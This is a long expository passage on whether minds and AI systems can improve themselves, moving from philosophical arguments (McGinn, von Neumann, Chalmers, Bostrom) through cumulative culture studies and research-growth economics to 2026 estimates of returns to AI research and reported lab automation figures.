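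McGinn's argument also has a gap. Physicists have formed concepts, such as the quantum field, that are very different from anything people perceive, so our ability to form concepts may be less restricted than he assumed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey cannot understand the questions that are beyond it, whereas humans can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This difference is real, but being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to understand its answer.

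The disagreement matters less for self-improvement than it may seem. Somebody could design a machine that plans or proves theorems better than any human without knowing how the brain produces consciousness. Even if humans can understand everything, they may not find the right explanations quickly enough for improvement to accelerate. McGinn's view would be an obstacle only if designing a better mind required an idea that humans cannot understand, and he did not argue that it does.

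### Objects simpler than their descriptions

A more direct obstacle would be that the brain is too complicated to understand itself. In his Second Lecture, von Neumann said that a simple automaton is usually harder to build than to describe, but he suspected that a very complicated one might be simpler than a full description of what it does.

Von Neumann's example was recognising a triangle. A triangle is easy to define as three straight lines that meet in a certain way, but people also see a triangle when its sides are curved, when only the corners are visible, or when it is just a shaded area. Covering each of these cases makes the definition longer, and triangles are only a tiny part of what people can recognise. He estimated that about two billion switching elements in the brain only organise what we see. He thought it possible that no description of visual similarity is simpler than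 a description of that part of the brain.

Von Neumann supported this with a theorem that he attributed to Kurt Gödel and admitted he was "twisting" a little. Burks could not work out which theorem he meant, so he wrote to Gödel. Gödel guessed that von Neumann meant his result that no language of a certain kind can define truth for its own sentences. A complete description of such a language requires new concepts from outside it. But Gödel pointed out that this does not make the description longer and may even make it shorter.

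He thought a universal computer was a clearer example. The machine is finite, but no general method can predict everything it will do, so a complete description of its behaviour would have to list infinitely many cases. He suggested that von Neumann's claim about very complicated finite machines could be a milder version of this.

Von Neumann's remark is therefore about describing everything an object does, while a constructor needs only a description of how to build it. That description can be much shorter than a list of the finished object's parts. The human genome, which guides the growth of the whole body, contains about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. The brain may have 100 trillion connections, and a list of them would take hundreds of terabytes. Growth and experience produce the detail that the genome leaves out, so a designer could in principle change how a brain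 develops without knowing every connection.

Nobody could memorise a complete wiring diagram, but files and computers can help with that limit of memory. As with software, improving one part does not require a complete description of the whole.

A brain can therefore improve on itself despite its complexity, but the complexity slows the work. If there is no short description of what the brain does, researchers cannot calculate the effects of a change from a few principles. They have to try the change and see what happens, and such experiments on human brains are slow and dangerous.

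### From an equal to a superior

Designing a successor avoids the danger of experimenting on one's own brain. I. J. Good's argument began with a machine that was already better than its designers, but people would first have to build one. The philosopher David Chalmers examined this step in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He argued, in outline:

1. If people build human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
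2. They will then be able to extend the method.
3. Extending it will produce AI that is more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers added the condition that nothing prevents this, such as a disaster or a decision not to continue.

A method of producing human-level intelligence can lead to greater intelligence only if the method is extendible. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but they have no way of making each child more intelligent than the last. Chalmers also mentioned copying a human brain into a computer. Once the copy is accurate enough, greater accuracy does not make it more intelligent. It might run faster, and researchers might learn to modify it, but they would then be doing more than copying. He thought that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution were more likely to be extendible.

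The argument is convincing if the people who build the system know what makes it intelligent, or at least have a process that keeps producing better systems when they give it more resources. But a method may keep producing better systems only up to a point. A program that learns by imitating human Go players may improve quickly until it plays about as well as they do, and then slow down because it has nothing better to imitate. AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit by learning from the results of its own games.

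AlphaGo Zero also shows that people can build something more skilful than they are without first improving their own minds. Its designers could tell who had won a game even though they could not have chosen its moves themselves. This is a good reason to think that building a superior successor is easier than redesigning oneself. Building a successor becomes harder when people cannot tell which of two answers is better, as may happen with a new scientific theory or an unfamiliar plan.

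The argument that an AI slightly better than humans would lead to one far better requires a further assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, each gain could be smaller than the last, as in the series of test scores that never reaches 2. Humans provide little evidence about the thesis, because nobody has yet designed successive minds of increasing intelligence.

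### How close humans are to the minimum

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. Our ancestors' intelligence increased gradually, and civilisation began soon afterwards by evolutionary standards. The first species to reach the necessary level would therefore start a civilisation before it had time to become much more intelligent.

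This is a plausible reason to think that intelligence could go well beyond the human level. The brain also has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither restriction applies to a machine. But about 200,000 years passed between the first modern humans and farming, which leaves some doubt about how close we are to the minimum, because individual intelligence may have been sufficient long before other conditions were right.

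Bostrom's minimum also differs from Hall's universality. A species could be intelligent enough to start a civilisation even if none of its members could improve their own minds without limit. No member could have built the civilisation alone either, since nobody works out writing, metalworking and calculus in a single lifetime.

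## Human culture and science

People could build a civilisation because each generation kept what earlier ones had worked out and added to it. Hall thought this was the best evidence for universality in his sense. Even if no individual mind can improve itself without limit, a group whose members share what they learn might be able to.

### The argument from the scientific community

A person takes in knowledge slowly, can probably hold only a limited amount of it, and then grows old and dies. Hall pointed out that the scientific community does not have these limits, and he saw no upper bound on what it could eventually learn. At any time, scientists share assumptions that restrict what they can discover, but over the centuries they have repeatedly replaced those assumptions. Some of the results are far from anything human brains evolved to deal with, such as the discovery that the ground,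 which feels still, is moving through space.

Hall also used the scientific community to answer the argument from bias, according to which any learner fast enough to be useful is likely to get stuck. A scientist with the wrong bias may stay stuck for life, but other scientists have different biases, and one of these may eventually fit the problem. Hall's example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the prevailing view in geology.

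In the Foresight Institute essay, Hall described how discoveries help later research by giving scientists better instruments, communication and modelling tools. An innovation may do little for its inventor, but it spreads and makes many others more productive. On this view, the stock of knowledge improves itself, and scientists are the medium that carries it.

Turing's comparison with a nuclear pile helps explain how a group can be above a threshold that its members are below. Suppose each idea leads a person who hears it to 0.2 new ideas on average. Someone working alone is far below critical size, and one idea from outside leads to only 1.25 ideas in total, including the original. If every new idea instead reaches six equally capable people, it produces 1.2 further ideas, and the total grows without limit. This calculation assumes the six people have different ideas. If they often have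 the same one, the group must be larger.

Hall concluded from this that an AI would not need some new kind of intelligence to be universal. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and connect them in the way scientists are connected. He expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared, because it would require a community of AIs, each as able as a research scientist. In the essay he predicted that AIs would follow the same curve of growing knowledge that humans would have followed, but would reach each point earlier.

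The inference is sound if the scientific community is universal and the machines can do what scientists do. But a community of AIs might be less varied than a human one. A thousand copies of one program would share its biases, so they might all get stuck at the same point. Faster thinking also does not speed up experiments. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for results, thinking 100 times as fast makes the project about twice as fast.

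Hall's claim that science has no upper bound is harder to assess, because it rests on a few centuries in which nobody has reached one. Science could look the same over that period if it were slowly approaching a limit.

### Where cumulative culture begins

Many animals learn from each other, but their traditions rarely seem to get more sophisticated. In cumulative culture, people pass on techniques that later people improve, a process often compared to a ratchet. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) tested what cumulative culture requires by giving the same kind of puzzle box to groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys.

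The box had three stages, each building on the one before. Pushing a door sideways released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The animals got carrot, apple and grapes, and the children, aged three or four, got increasingly attractive stickers.

| Group | Number tested | Time with the box | Got as far as stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
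|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 35 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 hours per group | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 22 in one year, 18 in the next | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

Of the other 16 children, eight solved the first stage and eight solved none. In a second experiment, the researchers trained one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to solve all three stages, but this did not help the other chimpanzees much.

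The children worked on the box together. They taught each other 23 times, always with spoken instructions such as "push that button there", and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. The researchers never saw the animals teach each other or give each other food. Each of the 15 children who reached stage 3 had been taught, had received gifts or had mostly copied others, while seven of the eight who solved nothing had no such support. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity together. They found no evidence for several other explanations, such as dominant animals keeping the box to themselves.

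The experiment lacked an important control, a test of children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) ran that test in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* and found that children could reach the last stage without any social support. The experiment therefore shows that children learn from each other far more than the animals do, but not that a group can get beyond what its members could invent alone. Reindl and colleagues also noted that researchers use conflicting definitions of cumulative culture. The experiment fits a definition based on the process of learning, but not one based on its product, which is what matters for Hall's argument.

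Two studies from 2024 used tasks that individuals had failed to solve. Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box that a bumblebee could open only by moving one tab out of the way, for no reward, and then pushing another. Bees that had access to the box for days never opened it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. Untrained bees then watched a demonstrator, and about a third of them learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step.

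Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a box that required several actions in a set order. None solved it in three months. The researchers then taught one animal in each group, and 14 others learned the skill from them.

These results blur the line, because they show that animals can learn things from each other that they did not invent when left alone. But people supplied the invention in both studies. Like von Neumann's constructor, the animals could use a design they were given, which is different from finding a better one. Neither study showed animals improving the skill and passing on the improved version. The primatologist Victoria Horner, quoted in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, thought cumulative culture in other species must be extremely rare if it exists, but that the evidence does not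 show chimpanzees lack it completely.

A difference of degree can still produce a sharp threshold. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, argue that the important quantity is how accurately learners copy. Suppose that a skill has k steps, that a learner copies each step correctly with probability q, and that every skilled person has three learners. The skill survives if

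3qᵏ > 1

If learners copy each step of a skill correctly with probability q = 0.8, the longest skill that can survive has four steps. With q = 0.95, it has 21. This is Eigen's error threshold applied to steps instead of symbols. A moderate difference in how accurately two species copy could therefore let one develop much more complex traditions than the other. Writing raises the limit further because a reader can go back and check.

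### The research equation

Economists have a simple equation for how fast knowledge accumulates once it can do so. Let A be the level of technology, measured by how much people can produce from given resources, and let S be research effort, such as the number of researchers. With suitable units,

growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up technological growth. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. With λ = ½, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce.

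Now suppose that S stays constant. If technology starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate c, then after t years it has reached

A = (1 + βct)^(1/β)

For any β above zero, technology eventually passes every fixed level, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and initial growth of 2% a year, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 100 and the third 200. A constant number of researchers therefore produces unbounded improvement without acceleration. This does not prove that real technology is unbounded, because the equation leaves out any ceiling.

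If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology settles into steady growth at λ/β times that rate. Acceleration requires research effort to grow faster and faster, which could happen if better technology itself led to more research. Suppose that S is proportional to A^k, so that k measures the strength of this feedback. Then the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^(λk − β)

Technological growth accelerates if λk is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. This threshold is sharp, but it depends on the whole loop between technology and research rather than on how intelligent any researcher is.

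### A million years of population growth

For most of history, the feedback worked through food: better technology fed more people, who then invented more technology. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines Thomas Malthus's argument that better technology mostly led to more people instead of richer people with the assumption that each person has the same chance of inventing something. Since everybody can use an invention without using it up, a population twice as large should advance twice as fast.

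If land accounts for about a third of production, the population that a given technology can support rises with the cube of A. The feedback k is then 3, and with λ = 1 the loop accelerates as long as β is below 3. In the simplest version of the model β is zero, and population grows at a rate proportional to its size. Kremer's estimates agree with this pattern until recently:

| Year | Population in millions | Growth a year | Time to double at that rate |
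|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,400 years |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

Across the whole period, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. This is accelerating improvement in the strict sense, but it could not continue. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve and concluded, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

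Kremer attributed the slowdown to rising incomes rather than to a shortage of ideas or food. Technology eventually advanced faster than the population could grow, so people became richer, and richer people tend to have fewer children. After that, better technology no longer led to many more potential inventors.

Kremer also had a test that did not depend on the shape of the curve. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off several regions from each other. If larger populations invent more, the largest regions should have had the most advanced technology when contact resumed around 1500. The order was as predicted:

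| Region | Land area in millions of square km | People per square km around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The people of a fifth region, tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Five regions would fall into the predicted order by chance only once in 120 times. But large regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the whole explanation. The simple model also predicted only about a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas.

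Tasmania may be the best evidence that groups have a threshold. Archaeologists have found that its people once made bone tools and later lost the ability. In a group of a few thousand, only a handful of people may know a skill well, and if they die before teaching it, the group has to invent it again. Kremer noted that if technology can be lost, a small enough population could stop advancing or go backwards. The Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else, so the size and isolation of the group would explain their losses.

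### Doubts about the early figures

Population figures for prehistory are estimates, since nobody took a census. According to Hanson (2000), Kremer's figures for dates before 10,000 BC come from just three estimates by Edward Deevey, which Hanson replaced with newer ones. Most of the later figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who relied on archaeology for the period before 200 BC and on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for later dates.

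Kremer argued that random errors would make his pattern harder to find. He got almost the same result using only data after 200 BC, and population also predicted growth in three other sets of estimates. But the economic historian Timothy Guinnane objected in 2023 that many of the atlas's figures are little more than guesses, and that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. Such errors are not random and could create a false link between population and technology.

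The shape of the curve is therefore uncertain. In some of Kremer's tests, the relationship disappeared for several centuries after the Roman Empire began to decline, and again around the Black Death. Hanson proposed instead that the growth rate was roughly constant for long periods and jumped to a much higher level with farming and again with industry. The data are too poor to rule out either account. We can be much more confident that growth sped up overall, because no plausible error in the early figures could make a population of a few million double every few decades for thousands of years.

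### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Much better data on research itself have been available since about 1930. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

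In the working paper for this study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) give results for many other fields. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could pay for, then divided each field's growth rate by this number to get research productivity. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen to 1/41 of its earlier level.

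| Field | Period | Change in research productivity a year | Estimate of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Sales of US companies | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet the estimate of β is far lower for chips because they improved so much. Doubling the number of transistors made further progress only about 15% harder, but there were more than 20 doublings. In the whole economy, one doubling of productivity would make further progress more than ten times harder.

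If research effort stopped growing, with β = 3.4 and productivity currently growing 1.5% a year, productivity would take about 190 years to double and nearly 2,000 more to double again. If growth stayed at 1.5%, each doubling would take 46 years. Hall cited the exponential growth of science and technology as evidence that the community improves itself, but much of that growth required ever more researchers.

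Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions this benchmark. Adding 1% to a modern chip means adding far more transistors than an early chip contained. Measured by transistors added, each researcher today achieves over 100,000 times as much as one in 1971. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but percentages are the right measure for deciding whether science accelerates, because acceleration means that doublings take less and less time.

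The results also assume that λ = 1. If researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work, some of the decline comes from that duplication rather than from ideas becoming harder to find. With λ = ½, the 23-fold rise in effort would count as less than a fivefold rise, and research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 8 or 9 instead of 41, which is still a large decline. Companies may also spend more of their research budgets on protecting their market position, which would look like falling productivity even if ideas were as easy to find as ever.

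The most important recent challenge comes from data on patents. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that American companies now get more patents for a given amount of research. Patents are also about as strongly correlated with productivity growth as they were four decades ago, but the growth that companies achieve apart from their patents has declined. An earlier version of the paper, based on 46 years of data, also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

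Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because companies can split one invention into several patents or patent things they would once have ignored. Even so, the finding weakens the claim that easy discoveries are running out. Doubling the level of technology the economy uses still takes more research than it used to, whether the obstacle is in the laboratory or the market. But if it is in the market, β is a poor guide to how hard the next discovery will be.

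### When humanity was above a threshold

Humans were able to accumulate culture long before anyone could have noticed that humanity was improving. According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, technology advanced extremely slowly until the last 10,000 years. At the growth rate Kremer gives for 10,000 BC, the population would have grown by less than 5% in 1,000 years. Small groups such as the Tasmanians could also drop below the level needed to keep their skills, even though the species as a whole stayed above it.

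The period of acceleration was much shorter. By Kremer's figures, it was well under way by the time of the first farmers and ended in the 1960s, when population growth peaked. Human brains hardly changed during those 10,000 years, so a system can accelerate for a long time while one of its most important parts stays fixed. The acceleration ended because the feedback from technology to the number of inventors weakened, not because people became less intelligent.

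Since then, technology has kept improving, but the improvement has not accelerated. Research effort in the United States has grown much faster than the population since the 1930s, mainly because the country has devoted a larger share of its resources to research. That share cannot rise above 100%, so this source of growth must eventually run out. The more optimistic forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* treats the slowdown of the last 50 years as a historical aberration, because people have usually become better at finding ideas faster than ideas have become harder to find. That may be true of the long run, but for most of that time the improvement depended on a growing population. For technology to accelerate again in the same way, it would have to produce more researchers, for example in the form of AI.

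## AI laboratories that use AI to build AI

AI companies are trying to build AI that can do a researcher's job. OpenAI, Anthropic and others already use AI for much of the work of building new AI models. Once AI can do a researcher's job, a laboratory can add researchers by running more copies of a program, without waiting for a population to grow. Forecasters therefore look for the threshold in the strength of the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, instead of in the ability of any one mind.

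### The threshold as a rate of return

Most forecasters start from the economists' research equation and let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. As before, λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β how much harder ideas become to find. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. Suppose that AI does all the research and the laboratory gets no new chips. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to

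A^(λ − β)

The loop accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Forecasters call r the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. At r = 1.2, doubling the input leads to 2.3 times as many AI researchers, which is more than enough to maintain the loop's pace. At r = 0.8, it leads to only 1.7 times as many, and the pace falls.

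Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and β is 0.5. Then λ = 0.6 gives r = 1.2, and λ = 0.4 gives r = 0.8:

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | About 7% shorter | About 7% longer |
| 10th doubling | 3.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 20th doubling | 1.6 months | 22.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 3.7 years | 7 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | 7.5 years | Never |

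At r = 1.2 the equation reaches infinity after about 7.5 years. After seven years it gives about 40 doublings, a trillionfold gain from the same chips. That is almost certainly impossible, so the equation must fail before then.

At r = 0.8, efficiency rises a thousandfold in seven years and keeps growing without limit, but more and more slowly. The threshold at r = 1 therefore differs from von Neumann's minimum, below which each machine makes something simpler than itself. An AI system can still make a better one when r is below 1, but progress does not accelerate.

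The two loops are also hard to tell apart at first. After one year, efficiency has risen 4.2-fold at r = 1.2 and 3.8-fold at r = 0.8, a difference that current measurements could easily miss.

The value of r also doesn't determine how fast progress is when the loop starts. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. Such companies now employ thousands. By the equation, a thousandfold rise in effort would make progress about 16 times as fast even with λ = 0.4. Progress would then slow, but from a very high speed. This calculation leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the main obstacle.

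### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate r using data from years when people did the work. If growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and research staff at leading laboratories about 1.24 times, which gives r = 1.07.

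Ege Erdil and colleagues applied similar methods to computer chess, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden applied them to computer vision. Daniel Eth and Davidson compared the doubling times of several kinds of software with the growth of research input. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, studied three areas of AI and measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each.

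| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
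| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. The value of r may also be lower on fixed chips. Computing power grew rapidly during the years these estimates cover, and some software advances, such as the transformer, the design behind most language models, help mainly at large scale. A laboratory with no new chips might find fewer such advances.

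Other omissions lower the estimates. Most of the estimates cover only the first stage of training, leaving out later training and better tools. They also measure the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the computing power needed to use one. Tadepalli's estimate mainly concerns the computing power needed for use, but published figures for that kind of progress differ by about a factor of ten.

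Chan and colleagues worked out what Ho and Whitfill's figures would imply. The averages for the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months and nothing else slows progress, then after about 17 months progress becomes ten times as fast, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The timing depends on λ − β, which r alone does not determine. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would then take about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, even though one would expect them to duplicate some of each other's work.

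Measuring research effort by the number of researchers has a more basic problem. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds that implausible. If he is right, a gain in ability may be worth more than any number of extra copies of an AI, and estimates based on efficiency alone leave out part of the self-improvement loop.

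### Whether experiments limit the loop

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory can run only 50 large experiments a year and each idea needs one, a million AI researchers could test no more ideas than a thousand could. But the million might choose better ideas, or find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments. People disagree about how far thinking can replace computing power.

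Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a fixed amount of computing power, but if σ is below 1, that fixed amount limits research effort no matter how many researchers there are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that when σ is below 1, the loop could explode only if each discovery made the next one enough easier to find. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

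They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far these companies shifted from staff towards chips as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The answer depended entirely on how they counted computing power:

- Counting all the computing power available for research, σ was 2.58, so thinking could readily replace it.
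- Counting only how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

For example, if a company gets ten times as much computing power for research, but its largest model also needs ten times as much, it has gained a great deal by the first count and nothing by the second. More efficient software doesn't change this, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest model by the same proportion.

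The data are too poor to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on how most of the companies divided their computing power, so they assumed that research always used a third as much as training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

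Much depends on whether small experiments can predict what happens in large models. Researchers already make some such predictions from very small models. If AI systems kept getting better at this, a fixed number of chips would support more and more useful experiments.

### Why full automation is a separate condition

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automating AI research from accelerating it, two steps that I. J. Good treated as one. AI research is automatable when AI can make advances at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. An acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress speeds up without any increase in people, chips or other outside inputs. The example with r = 0.8 meets only the first condition, because AI does all the research but progress still slows down.

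A high r is not enough either, as long as people have to do part of the work. If AI does 26% of a laboratory's work instantly and people do the other 74% at their usual speed, the work takes 74% as long, so research is at most 1.35 times as fast. If AI does 90%, the limit is 10 times. These limits assume that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, they rise to about 2.2 times and 370 times.

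Progress can accelerate while AI does only part of the work, provided that its share grows fast enough. Tadepalli shows that a self-sustaining acceleration needs sufficiently fast gains in both efficiency and capability, and he defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do. Without gains in capability, a growing amount of AI labour sits idle until people finish the remaining tasks. Without gains in efficiency, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

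To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon", a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Between 2023 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 131 days. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people now had to do 50% of the work, three more doublings would reduce their share to 20%, 8% and then 3%.

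Tadepalli counts only the 46% of growth in time horizons attributed to better software, because a loop on fixed chips would not benefit from growing computing power. The return for capability is still 3.45, well above the required 1, and the return for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table.

Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. He chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, so the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, as he stresses. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws.

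The estimate for capability is probably less reliable than it looks. It assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it, but a research project may be difficult because nobody knows which question to ask. The model also leaves out experiments, so the loop could run short of computing power even if both conditions hold.

### The time each round takes

In the research equation, improvement is continuous, but laboratories improve their models in rounds. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the effect of this difference in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Capability therefore cannot become infinite by a particular date, however much each round adds.

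AI progress can accelerate even if every round of improvement takes the same time. Suppose each round takes three months, about as long as a large training run can take today, and four successive models are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as capable as their predecessors. Capability then rises 1,024-fold in a year. The average doubling takes three months in the first round and about three weeks in the fourth.

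Capability could run to infinity only if the rounds got shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord considers this highly unlikely. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up while machines replace the slower human steps, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. The chips, the training data or the basic design of the software could set the final limit, which might be far below the highest possible intelligence.

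This removes the infinity from the forecasts but leaves the practical problem. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

Ord also argues that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is heading for infinity, because the returns may change later. An r above 1 is evidence that progress is accelerating now, but it is weak evidence of how long the acceleration will last.

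### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have an interest in how it looks. The figures in this table are all self-reported:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led | About 1%, early 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
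| How often Claude made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that went to running coding models internally | Start of 2026 | About 100 times as high, July 2026 |

The 26% figure is the most relevant because it covers research and development as a whole. "Led" means that Claude did the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated each one. It used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so nobody outside the company can check the ratings.

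AI can do a larger share of the work without an equally large increase in speed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible because, by the calculation above, AI that did 26% of the work would make research at most 1.35 times as fast if it gave no help with the rest and one task could not substitute for another.

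OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration", also from September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks. The writer Ramez Naam looked for signs of acceleration in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" the same month, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

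In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test in which they gave agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, but they suggest that writing and running the code is no longer the main obstacle to automating research.

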